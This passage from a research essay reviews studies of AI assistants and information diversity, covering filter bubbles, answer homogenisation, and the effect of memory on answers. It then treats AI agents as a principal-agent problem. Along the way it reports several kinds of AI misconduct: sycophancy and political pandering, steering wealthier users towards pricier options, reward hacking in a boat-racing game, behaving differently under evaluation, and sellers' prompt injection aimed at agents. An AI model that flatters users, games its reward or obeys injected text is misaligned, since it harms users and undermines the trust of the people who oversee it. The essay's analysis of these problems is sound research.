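A narrower selection does harm only if it affects what people know, believe or do. Many of the experiments measured affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other political party and its supporters. They often did this by asking people to rate both sides from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content for a randomly chosen group within a sample of 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US election. Like-minded content made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The share from sources on the other side rose from 21% to 28%, which accounted for less than half of the difference. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly, including polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of more than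 0.12 standard deviations. People also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they did see, which partly offset the reduction.

Guess and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of the chronological feed on polarisation or political knowledge over three months. In a related Facebook experiment, removing reshared posts cut the political news in participants' feeds by more than half. According to Scimex, a science news service, participants then knew less about the news, but their polarisation didn't change significantly. Losing information may therefore harm people even when their polarisation doesn't change.

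These experiments are good evidence that making established users' feeds less one-sided for a few months does little to their political attitudes, but weaker evidence that the feeds never had an effect. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had been using Facebook for years, and that adding like-minded content might do more than removing it. YouTube experiments published in 2025 found that short exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had only limited effects on polarisation, but an agent could filter someone's information for much longer.

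The X experiment supports this caution. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching off does little because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have reacted differently because of their personalities.

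The tone of what people see may matter more than how one-sided it is. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week, so that they saw more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. If the same is true of agents, one that summarised both sides' angriest arguments could increase hostility more than one that calmly summarised a single side.

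Broadening a feed can also reduce polarisation slightly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Together, the five reduced the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. One ranking added posts from 95 credible news outlets with a range of political views, up to 15% of the feed. It reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, one of the two largest effects among the five, but didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. People who received it also reported worse experiences on the platforms, so an agent that broadened its user's reading might get lower ratings.

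## Do AI assistants narrow or widen what people read?

In most tests so far, AI assistants narrowed the information they passed on. Language models produce a smaller range of claims than a web search, and an assistant with stored notes about its user gives that user less varied answers. But in the largest experiment on real readers, people who got AI answers on a newspaper's website were shown more topics than people who got only a list of articles, and the topics they saw also overlapped more from reader to reader.

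These studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Most measured output (what a system writes in reply to a request), and a few measured exposure (what real people are shown). None of the main studies tracked whether an assistant's selection changed what real people believed.

### Fewer claims than a web search

The broadest test of homogenisation comes from a team led from Copenhagen. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, had 27 language models write about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims and grouped together the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated an effective number of claims for each topic:

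effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. Four equally common claims give an effective number of 4. If one claim makes up 70% and three others make up 10% each, the number is only about 2.6, because a reader would mostly see the same claim.

For comparison, the researchers took up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. The pages had an average effective number of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The search results were therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which means GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than the search results. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and reports "18.7 per cent less".) The real gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages captured a smaller share of the web's variety than the samples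 of responses did of each model's.

Variety rose from one version to the next in every model family except Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Both date from 2025, so the best current models may have narrowed the gap further. Larger models, however, were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements.

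The models also favoured English-language writing. For topics tied to a particular country, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English pages significantly more for five of the eight countries, and did not match the local pages significantly more for any of them. All the requests were in English, so a user writing in Hindi might get different results.

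Wright and colleagues measured the pool of claims that all users draw on between them, and that pool is smaller if everyone asks a model. Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages or 200 AI essays on one topic, though, and someone who opens two search results may well meet fewer claims than someone who reads one long AI answer. A smaller pool also isn't necessarily worse, because a false claim on a web page adds as much to the variety as a true one.

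### Different systems, different sources

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked at where AI search gets its information. They took 11,000 queries that people had typed into Google and ran them through several systems, including GPT-4o-mini with web search and the AI Overviews that Google places above its results.

| | Google's ordinary results | Google AI Overviews | GPT with search |
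|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per query | 9 to 10 | 7 on average | 3 (median) |
| Queries citing Wikipedia | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Share of citations: social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of citations: encyclopedias and reference | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| Share of citations: news outlets | about 2% | about 2% | 7.2% |

Google's two lists of most-cited websites overlapped by 68%, but GPT's list overlapped with each of them by only about a quarter. Huang and colleagues call the result "answer bubbles", in which different systems give different pictures of the world in response to the same question. The researchers gave the systems no information about a user's tastes or views, so these bubbles depend on which system a person uses rather than on personalization.

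The summaries narrowed the sources further. They drew on Wikipedia more than its share of the cited material would suggest, and under-used social media and forums by up to 22 percentage points. They also used fewer tentative words such as "perhaps", which made up 2.5% of GPT's text without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of the AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues conclude that search makes the text less cautious but no less confident. Their figures are less clear-cut, since words expressing certainty also became rarer, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and 0.5% in the AI Overviews.

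These findings describe AI answers to mostly factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old and small model. But few readers are likely to look elsewhere for what a summary leaves out. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on ordinary Google results about half as often when an AI summary appeared, and clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

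### What stored notes do to the answers

Personal bubbles require a system that knows something about its user. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agent memory makes answers less varied. They built 1,000 test cases from real conversations with chatbots. Each pairs a lasting preference that the user had expressed with an open question on a related subject that didn't call for that preference. They give the example of a user who has complained about immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that remembers the complaint may keep suggesting negative stories about foreigners.

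The researchers hid the conversation containing the preference among unrelated ones and had five memory systems turn the whole history into stored notes. Six language models then answered each question ten times. A separate model grouped answers that would help the person asking in much the same way. The table gives the average number of groups.

| Model | No memory | Whole history supplied | Average with stored memory |
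|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 3.67 | 3.54 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.56 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.58 | 2.87 | 2.54 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.30 | 2.47 | 1.99 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3.05 | 3.55 | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.82 | 3.15 | 2.19 |

Every model gave less varied answers with stored memory. In about 34% of cases, all ten answers were essentially the same, compared with 6% without memory. Tan and colleagues also found that entropy, a measure that falls when most of the answers belong to one group, was 34.1% lower with memory. Supplying the whole history made little difference on average, although it contained the same preference. The narrowing therefore seems to come mostly from how a memory system selects a few facts about the user and presents them to the model.

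The size of the effect partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that produced varied answers in an early test without memory, and for which the user's preference remained a natural answer. Memory has much less to influence in many everyday requests, such as converting a currency. The researchers also didn't test the memory features built into chatbots such as ChatGPT, which may work differently.

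The study also doesn't measure whether memory reduces homogenisation by making the answers given to different people less alike.

Less varied answers may still include things the user doesn't want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied whether personal context makes models agree with people more. The team, from MIT and Penn State, had 38 students use a chatbot for their normal queries for two weeks, about 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models respond to ten personal dilemmas with no context, with a student's past conversations, or with a short profile based on those conversations.

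The ten dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the forum's users had decided that the person had behaved badly. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Change with past conversations | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
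| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The stored profile raised agreement most in three of the five models. But the researchers supplied it with an instruction to personalise the response, which they think may have mattered more than the facts about the student. Some models became more agreeable even after reading random conversations unrelated to the user. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, did not become more sycophantic when given a profile.

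Political mirroring is closer to the idea of a filter bubble. Jain and colleagues had two of the models explain possible government policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Supplying past conversations made no significant difference overall. But explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher when the model could accurately infer a student's politics than when it could infer nothing. The researchers didn't test stored profiles on this task, so the large effect on personal advice may not extend to politics.

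In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warned that people who let a model do their thinking may end up in an echo chamber "that you can't escape". His study measured what the models wrote, but not how it affected the students or whether they could escape an echo chamber.

*AI Pandering* (2026) tested news recommendations more directly by having language models play users with different politics. These simulated users talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources depending on the user's politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60 to 90% of conversations, they moved towards the user's initial view, most strongly when that view was extreme.

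This is the best evidence here that an assistant can create separate political bubbles. The effect didn't require stored memory, because the chatbots picked up the user's politics during the conversation. But the evidence covers only the chatbots' output, and a language model playing a partisan may give stronger or more consistent hints than a real person. Real people may also partly narrow what they read themselves, as they did on search engines. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and others in which people searched more selectively when they used a language model to learn about political subjects.

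### The Washington Post experiment

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, measured what 37,561 readers were shown. In October and November 2024, The Washington Post randomly assigned people who searched its website to see either an ordinary list of articles or the same list with an AI answer above it, citing up to five articles.

The researchers sorted the newspaper's archive into 58 topics and defined shared information as the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the control group. They measured breadth with Wright and colleagues' formula, counting topics instead of claims. The table's middle column covers both the AI answers on the screen and the articles people opened, and the last column covers only the articles.

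| | Control group | AI group, answers and articles | AI group, articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers reached by shared topics | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |
| Effective number of topics across the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |

On the full count, the AI answers reduced both of the problems Sunstein worried about. Readers encountered a wider range of topics, and more of them encountered the same core topics. The average reader consumed 69% more shared information. Breadth and common ground increased together because the AI group got more information of every kind. They searched 29% more often, and each search came with a summary of several articles.

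The result depends heavily on counting an answer as something the reader consumed. Lee and colleagues gave each answer the same weight as an opened article, whether or not anyone read it. The answers averaged roughly 100 words and the articles about 1,200. If an answer counted for a twelfth of an article, the rise in shared information would be about 7%. An answer also counts as a blend of the topics in all the articles it cites, so this method makes it broader than most single articles. The increase in breadth remained when the researchers classified the text of the answers instead, and when they halved the weight of each answer.

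When only opened articles are counted, each reader's range of topics didn't change significantly, and slightly fewer readers reached a shared topic. But their reading did shift towards less popular topics. This is the experiment's strongest evidence of widening because it is based on the articles people chose to open. The cause is unclear, since readers in the AI group didn't search for less popular topics, and the articles cited in the answers were no less popular on average than those in the ordinary results.

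The evidence for greater overlap has another weakness. Lee and colleagues scored a pair of readers as having nothing in common if either had no recorded consumption. AI answers gave many more people some recorded consumption, which alone raised the average overlap. Among pairs in which both readers had consumed something, the AI group looked more or less alike depending on how the researchers assigned topics.

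The answers do not appear to have been personalised. Lee and colleagues describe a tool that retrieves articles matching the query and summarises them. They don't mention it using a reader's history, though they don't explicitly rule it out. According to the newspaper's own description, quoted in infoDOCKET's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024), the tool uses only articles the Post has published and gives no answer if it finds too little relevant reporting. Everyone in the experiment was therefore searching one newspaper's archive, and could have read about a wide range of topics while seeing only the Post's view of each.

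For these reasons, the experiment is weak evidence against personal bubbles, since a tool without memory can do little to create them. It is better evidence that an AI summary need not confine people to a few popular subjects. Publishers are already moving to personalised tools. According to Axios' *New York Post launches "Hamilton" AI chatbot* (2026), the New York Post's chatbot is part of a set of products meant to give readers more personalised recommendations. A similar experiment with that chatbot could produce different results.

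The findings from Copenhagen and Washington are also compatible, because Wright and colleagues counted the claims made about a given topic, while Lee and colleagues counted the topics. An assistant could introduce its users to more topics while giving everyone the same few facts about each.

### Would chatbots make opinion more moderate?

Some writers welcome a degree of homogenisation. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), found that all the chatbots he tested nudged conversations away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones that experts would accept, even Grok, which guided people towards the centre-right. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes his opening argument, in which he groups chatbots with radio and television. Radio and television were expensive to enter, so experts and elites had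 most of the say.

The philosopher Dan Williams had made a similar case earlier that month. According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, he argued that social media helped populists by exposing voters to views that established gatekeepers had kept out, and that language models will shift the balance back towards evidence and expertise. Williams built on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who calls language models an "epistemically converging" technology because they bring people's views of reality closer together.

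Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds a commercial reason to expect this. Chatbots answer the questions people ask instead of promoting whatever holds attention, as feeds do. AI companies also build their models mainly for businesses, and lawyers and bankers won't pay for a model that gets its facts wrong.

Burn-Murdoch's analysis simulated changes in opinion and did not measure real people's beliefs. According to James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch created simulated users from survey responses and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion by weighting the old opinion at 80% and the chatbot's position at 20%. Rosen-Birch objects that the research cited for the 20% figure tested models that had been told to persuade people, so it is weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

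This method would also show a moderating effect for a chatbot that mostly mirrors its users. Suppose two people hold positions of 0 and 10 on a political scale. If a chatbot answers 5 to both, the formula moves them to 1 and 9. If it leans towards each person's view and answers 2 and 8, they move to 0.4 and 9.6, which still counts as convergence. The formula would show people moving apart only if the chatbot gave answers more extreme than their own.

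Burn-Murdoch's finding and the one in *AI Pandering* can therefore both be correct, because a chatbot may move most of the way towards a partisan's views and still be more moderate than the partisan. The effect on society depends on whether real people follow the chatbot towards the centre or take its partial agreement as support for what they already think, and neither study can show which happens.

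Memory and chosen personas could weaken the moderating effect further. According to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants its product to take a middle position by default but let users push it a long way. If a user asks for a conservative chatbot, he said, "it should reflect you." Kotran's argument about business customers doesn't rule this out, because a company can sell lawyers an accurate model and still offer everyone else a choice of political outlook.

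But many people never change a default setting, so a moderate default could still have a large effect. The case for moderation is strongest for assistants with no memory and a single personality, which are also the most likely to give everybody the same view. Whether that is good depends partly on how often the experts are right. If they are wrong, a public that gets its information from a few similar models may take longer to find out.

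### Following people who use agents

None of these studies follows people whose agents choose their information for them. The Post's readers typed their own searches and could scroll down to the ordinary results. Jain's students used a chatbot for two weeks, but the researchers used the students' conversations to generate test responses and did not track whether their views changed. The users in *AI Pandering* and in Burn-Murdoch's analysis were language models.

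In April 2026, CJR wrote that no study had directly tested how personalisation features affect the news and sources people get. *MemBubble* has since measured how memory affects the variety of answers, but not which news real users read.

Researchers could test this by giving several hundred people an agent that prepares their daily news, with its memory switched on for a random half. After six months, they could compare the sources each group had seen, what people knew about current events and how they felt about their political opponents. A third group that found its own news would show whether either kind of agent gave people a narrower range of sources than they normally find themselves. In one respect, this should be easier than studying social media, because an agent's software can record every page it found, opened and left out. Robertson and colleagues needed a browser extension to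 learn what Google had shown people.

### Widening the answers again

Switching off the assistant's memory is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. In Tan and colleagues' tests, models without memory gave more varied answers than models with it, whichever memory system they used. But the user then has to repeat her diet, her budget and everything else she wanted the assistant to remember. She could instead switch memory off just for news and politics, where the Oxford symposium participants thought personalisation was most dangerous.

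Giving the model the user's whole history can keep the information while narrowing answers less. On average, variety stayed about where it was without memory, although the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 narrowed. In Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini, past conversations also raised sycophancy much less than a stored profile did, but in Llama they raised it more. The histories in *MemBubble* were fairly short, however, and an agent that had worked for someone for years would have far more to read before each task. The choice of memory system also matters, since entropy fell by 47% with the worst of the five and by 22% with the best.

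Users may not have much control over what an assistant remembers, though letting them edit it is the solution Lanier wanted in 1995. CJR describes a study of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% of the entries without a user's request. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back memories that a user had deleted. Neither finding shows whether people who edit an assistant's memories get more varied information. To edit them for that purpose, a user would first have to guess which of many harmless-looking notes was affecting her news.

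Asking for variety is easier, but it may not be enough. Tan and colleagues found that simple measures users could take themselves did not effectively close the gap. Similarly, the simulated film and book fans described earlier had trouble escaping an accurate recommendation system even when they tried. A specific request may still work, because asking for the three best arguments against a street closure gives an agent much less room to fall back on its user's preferences than asking for "a range of views".

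Homogenisation needs different remedies, since an assistant with no memory can still give everyone the same claims. In Wright and colleagues' study, letting models search the web before answering raised the average effective number of claims from about 940 to about 1,600, closing roughly 30% of the gap with the web pages. The gain was larger for countries whose search results were more varied, and the United States benefited more than most. Wright and colleagues warn that the gain could disappear if the web fills up with text written by language models.

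Jain and colleagues also propose several designs that they did not test. An assistant could show the notes it used for each answer, let the user turn personalisation up or down, or offer another point of view when it detects too much agreement. To detect this, the software could generate a second answer without any personal context and compare the two. The user could also see both. The shopkeeper would then get two briefings on the street closure, one written with her old objection in memory and one without it, but the assistant would have to run the search twice.

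## Why might an agent pursue something other than what its user wants?

An AI agent can work against its user's interests even if nobody designed it to. Its goal may poorly reflect what the user wants, its provider may earn more if it makes a different choice, or sellers may have shaped what it reads so that it picks them. Economists have long studied a similar difficulty among people, called the principal-agent problem.

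Suppose a homeowner hires an estate agent who earns 1.5% of the sale price. Waiting another month might raise the price by £10,000, but the estate agent would get only £150 of that, so he would rather sell now. He also knows the local market better than she does, so she can't easily tell whether the current offer is good. His pay depends on completing a sale, which can be measured but only partly reflects how well he has served her.

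LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains the two best-known gaps in what a principal knows. Moral hazard arises when she can't observe whether the agent's actions serve her, and adverse selection when she can't properly assess the agent before hiring it. The traveller from Leeds faces both, since she doesn't see the AI agent's search and can't judge the agent until she has used it. If she knew everything the agent knew, she could in theory set terms that gave even an agent with different interests a reason to serve her. An agent that shares her goals can still serve her badly if one of them lacks information the other has.

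### Where the comparison with people fails

Human agents bring their own interests to a job, such as protecting a salary, whereas an AI model's tendencies come from training. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note that an AI agent and its designer share the same goal in principle, because the designer sets it. A conflict arises when the goal the designer specified differs from the one she meant. A bonus wouldn't help, but changing the agent's training or instructions might.

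Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite controlled experiments in which models behaved differently when evaluated. But an agent may not serve its user's interests even if it has nothing to gain. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) found in *Et Tu, Brute?* that 8 of 13 models steered wealthier users towards more expensive options without being told to.

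Models also lack some of the reasons people have to do a job well. A human consultant wants a project to succeed partly because it will look good on his CV. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* that an AI adviser's reward can depend only on its exchange with the user, so training favours advice that seems helpful at the time over advice that turns out well. They show that a rational user might gain nothing from such an adviser even if everything it said was true, because it could overemphasise unusual features of a product. Developers can measure more of what an agent does than they can with an adviser, such as whether a hotel booking went through, but they may never learn whether the hotel suited the traveller.

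A provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, the agent "is not fixed at the moment of delegation". A year of good bookings is therefore weaker evidence that the next booking will be good than it would be for a human assistant, who remains the same person.

### Goals that only approximate what the user wants

Developers can't train a model directly on what users want, so they use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in such as a rating or a passed test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points. The system got a high score by circling the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

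Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much harm comes from targeting a measure depends on the errors in it.

Suppose an agent chooses hotels by their ratings, and each rating equals the hotel's true value to the traveller plus a random error. The average rating is 70, the errors average zero, and they are as widely spread as the true values. The agent picks the top-rated hotel, which has 90. A hotel usually reaches the top because it is good and also because its error happened to be favourable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for what to expect:

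expected true value = average + (rating − average) × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true values, and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are equal, only half of the hotel's 20-point advantage is real.

| Spread of errors compared with true values | Share of the advantage that is real | Expected true value of a hotel rated 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 80% | 86 |
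| Equal | 50% | 80 |
| Twice as wide | 20% | 74 |

The formula assumes that true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves. If all the ratings are equally reliable, the top-rated hotel is then still the best choice, though the traveller gets less than the rating promised. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because an agent can discount ratings according to their reliability. For example, if the average rating is 70, a hotel rated 95 by a handful of guests has an expected value of 82.5 when half of its advantage over the average is real. A hotel rated 90 by hundreds of guests, with 90% of its advantage real, is the better choice at 88.

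Occasional enormous errors are more dangerous than small ones. Suppose that one hotel in 200 has bought enough fake reviews to outrank every honest hotel. An agent that compares 10 hotels has a 5% chance of including one of these and therefore choosing it. If it compares 500, the chance is 92%. An agent can therefore make a worse choice than a person would because it searches more widely.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a measure's errors follow a bell curve, its link to the goal weakens only very slowly as the measure rises, but when extreme errors are much more common, a higher score can go with a worse outcome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true values and still finds that extreme errors can cause this harm.

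A measure can also fail outside the conditions in which it was accurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes experiments in which researchers optimised language models against a proxy for a "gold" scoring model, which stood in for human judgement. The gold score rose at first, then fell as the proxy score kept rising. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing the models beyond the range of answers on which the proxy had learned to score. For instance, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

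### What nobody measures

Even an accurate measure causes trouble if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding one task draws effort away from others that are harder to measure. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid by the piece may neglect quality or mistreat the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be best even when one task can be measured well and people respond strongly to incentives.

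*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In its model, an agent divides limited effort among several aspects of its work, guided partly by its training score and partly by what its principal values. Suppose an agent can spend effort on finding an answer or on checking it. The user values both equally, but the score covers only finding. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that doubling the effort on either raises its quality by about 41%.

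An agent that served the user perfectly would split its effort evenly between finding and checking. If the score and the user's values influence the agent equally, it spends 80% of its effort on finding and 20% on checking, and the user loses about 5% of the possible value. If the score has 90% of the influence, the agent spends only 1% of its effort on checking, and the user loses about 23%. Training the model to give some weight to unmeasured qualities can therefore prevent most of the loss.

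Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with others. If one in five pairs of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 19 qualities to check, and one with 50 tools has at least 295. Developers are unlikely to expand their tests that fast. But the neglect of unmeasured qualities worsens only if the score's overall influence stays strong as its coverage shrinks. If the score gives each measured quality the same weight as before while the unmeasured ones multiply, the measured ones take a smaller share of the agent's effort in this model.

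Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from Holmstrom and Milgrom's work that developers should sometimes reward the measurable part of a task less than they could. A self-driving car rewarded too heavily for speed, for example, may learn little about letting other drivers merge.

### Instructions with gaps

A user's instructions can be incomplete, just as a training score can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare designers' goals for AI with contracts, which almost never provide for every possible event. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday, for example, may not cover hurricanes. People leave gaps because they can't think of everything, because writing it all down costs too much, or because they expect to settle some points later.

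The traveller's request for a trip under £600 similarly doesn't rule out a ticket she can't change or a hotel above a nightclub. It could take her longer to list everything she would object to than to book the trip herself.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later appears in its path, a robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes will knock it over. A human worker with an equally narrow contract will walk around the vase, because he understands that the contract has unwritten terms. If he breaks the vase, he may have to pay, lose his job or feel guilty.

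Today's language models have an advantage over that robot because they have learned from a great deal of writing about how people expect each other to behave. But a model that knows a norm may not act on it, and it doesn't face the penalties that the worker does. Norms also depend on circumstances. The worker should probably break the vase to save time if the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Even an agent that usually fills gaps in its instructions sensibly will sometimes need to ask the user what to do.

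### The provider's own interests

An agent can also understand its user perfectly and still favour the company behind it. Suppose hotel A is worth £80 to the traveller, over and above what she pays, and gives the agent's provider a £2 commission. Hotel B is worth £74 to her and pays £12. The agent chooses the hotel with the highest total of

value to the user + w × commission

where w is the weight that the agent's choices give to the provider's income.

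| w | Hotel A | Hotel B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 74.0 | A |
| 0.3 | 80.6 | 77.6 | A |
| 0.6 | 81.2 | 81.2 | Tie |
| 1 | 82.0 | 86.0 | B |

Once w exceeds 0.6, the agent switches to hotel B. The provider gains £10 and the traveller loses £6, but she sees only a recommendation for a pleasant hotel within her budget.

If a provider tests several versions of its agent and keeps the one that brings in the most money, that version may behave as if w were above 0.6, even if nobody wrote w into the software. The provider might not know why that version earns more.

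The agent could also favour hotel B even if it ignores commission when ranking the hotels. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how a platform can influence a choice through the questions it asks. If hotel B has a gym and hotel A is quieter, the agent might ask whether the traveller wants a gym but never mention noise. She then gets the hotel that suits her less, even though she answered truthfully and the agent followed her answer.

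Similar conflicts exist on ordinary websites. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that shopping sites often charge sellers a share of the price, so they earn more when a customer buys a more expensive version of a product. A site that charges 10% would make £6 on £60 headphones and £12 on a £120 pair.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by late October they were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them. The system infers a user's intent over several turns of conversation and auctions the ad space, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And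 Serves Ads* (2026).

Unlike the hotel commission, these ads don't influence what ChatGPT tells people, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If so, w is zero for advertisers. OpenAI also says that it labels the ads and doesn't show them to subscribers to Plus and higher tiers. It reported that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but this is weak evidence that the answers are independent, because users wouldn't lose trust over a bias they couldn't detect.

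Even with a strict separation, a company that sells ads gains when people use its product more. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict of interest exists whenever what increases engagement differs from what is good for users. The conflict may not be visible in any single exchange, because each response can look helpful. Even after the company corrects one bad habit in the model, it still has the same interest when it makes its next design decision.

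An agent may also answer to people other than its user. At work, a manager's interests may differ from the company's. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes models that treated an executive's bonus as a business reason for a recommendation. LaCroix argues that the question of whether an AI system is aligned is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

### Sellers and publishers

An agent may choose badly even if its provider is entirely on the user's side, because other people write most of what it reads. Some of their influence is harmless or useful. For example, a hotel that publishes accurate, machine-readable prices and room sizes makes comparison easier. But the hotel could also fill its website with claims that language models tend to repeat, buy fake reviews, or hide text telling any visiting agent to recommend it, which is called prompt injection.

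Lanier predicted in 1995 that "counter-agent agencies" would do this kind of work. E-Commerce Times' *How AI Agents Are Rewiring Market Power and Brand Visibility* (2026) describes brands rethinking their marketing and the signals that make them look trustworthy to agents. It is unclear how much this distorts agents' choices. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evidence about AI as an intermediary concerns chatbots and AI search, because agents that carry out tasks are still at an early stage.

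Sellers have more to gain from influencing an agent than from influencing one shopper, because a sentence on a website that changes a widely used model's choice may change it for thousands of customers. A hotel can also ask the same agent about itself repeatedly and adjust the wording on its website until the agent recommends it.

Some sellers will have their own agents, which can try to extract information. If the traveller's agent reveals that she is willing to pay £600, the seller may offer £595. According to *Loyal Agents* (2026), earlier research on agents' loyalty didn't directly study how well they guard information under this kind of pressure.

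Publishers have a further problem, because an agent may read a page without showing its user the ads. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict: publishers want agents to pass their ads on, providers have little reason to carry ads that earn them nothing, and users probably prefer answers without ads. One proposed solution is for publishers to share ad revenue with providers. That would help pay for the writing that agents depend on, but also give providers a financial interest in which pages their agents use, much like the commission from hotel B.

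### What the user wants now and later

What people ask for now can differ from what they would endorse later. Suppose a man tells his agent in January not to let him order takeaway more than once a week. On a Friday in March, he asks it to order his second takeaway of the week. The agent has to disobey either his earlier instruction or his present one.

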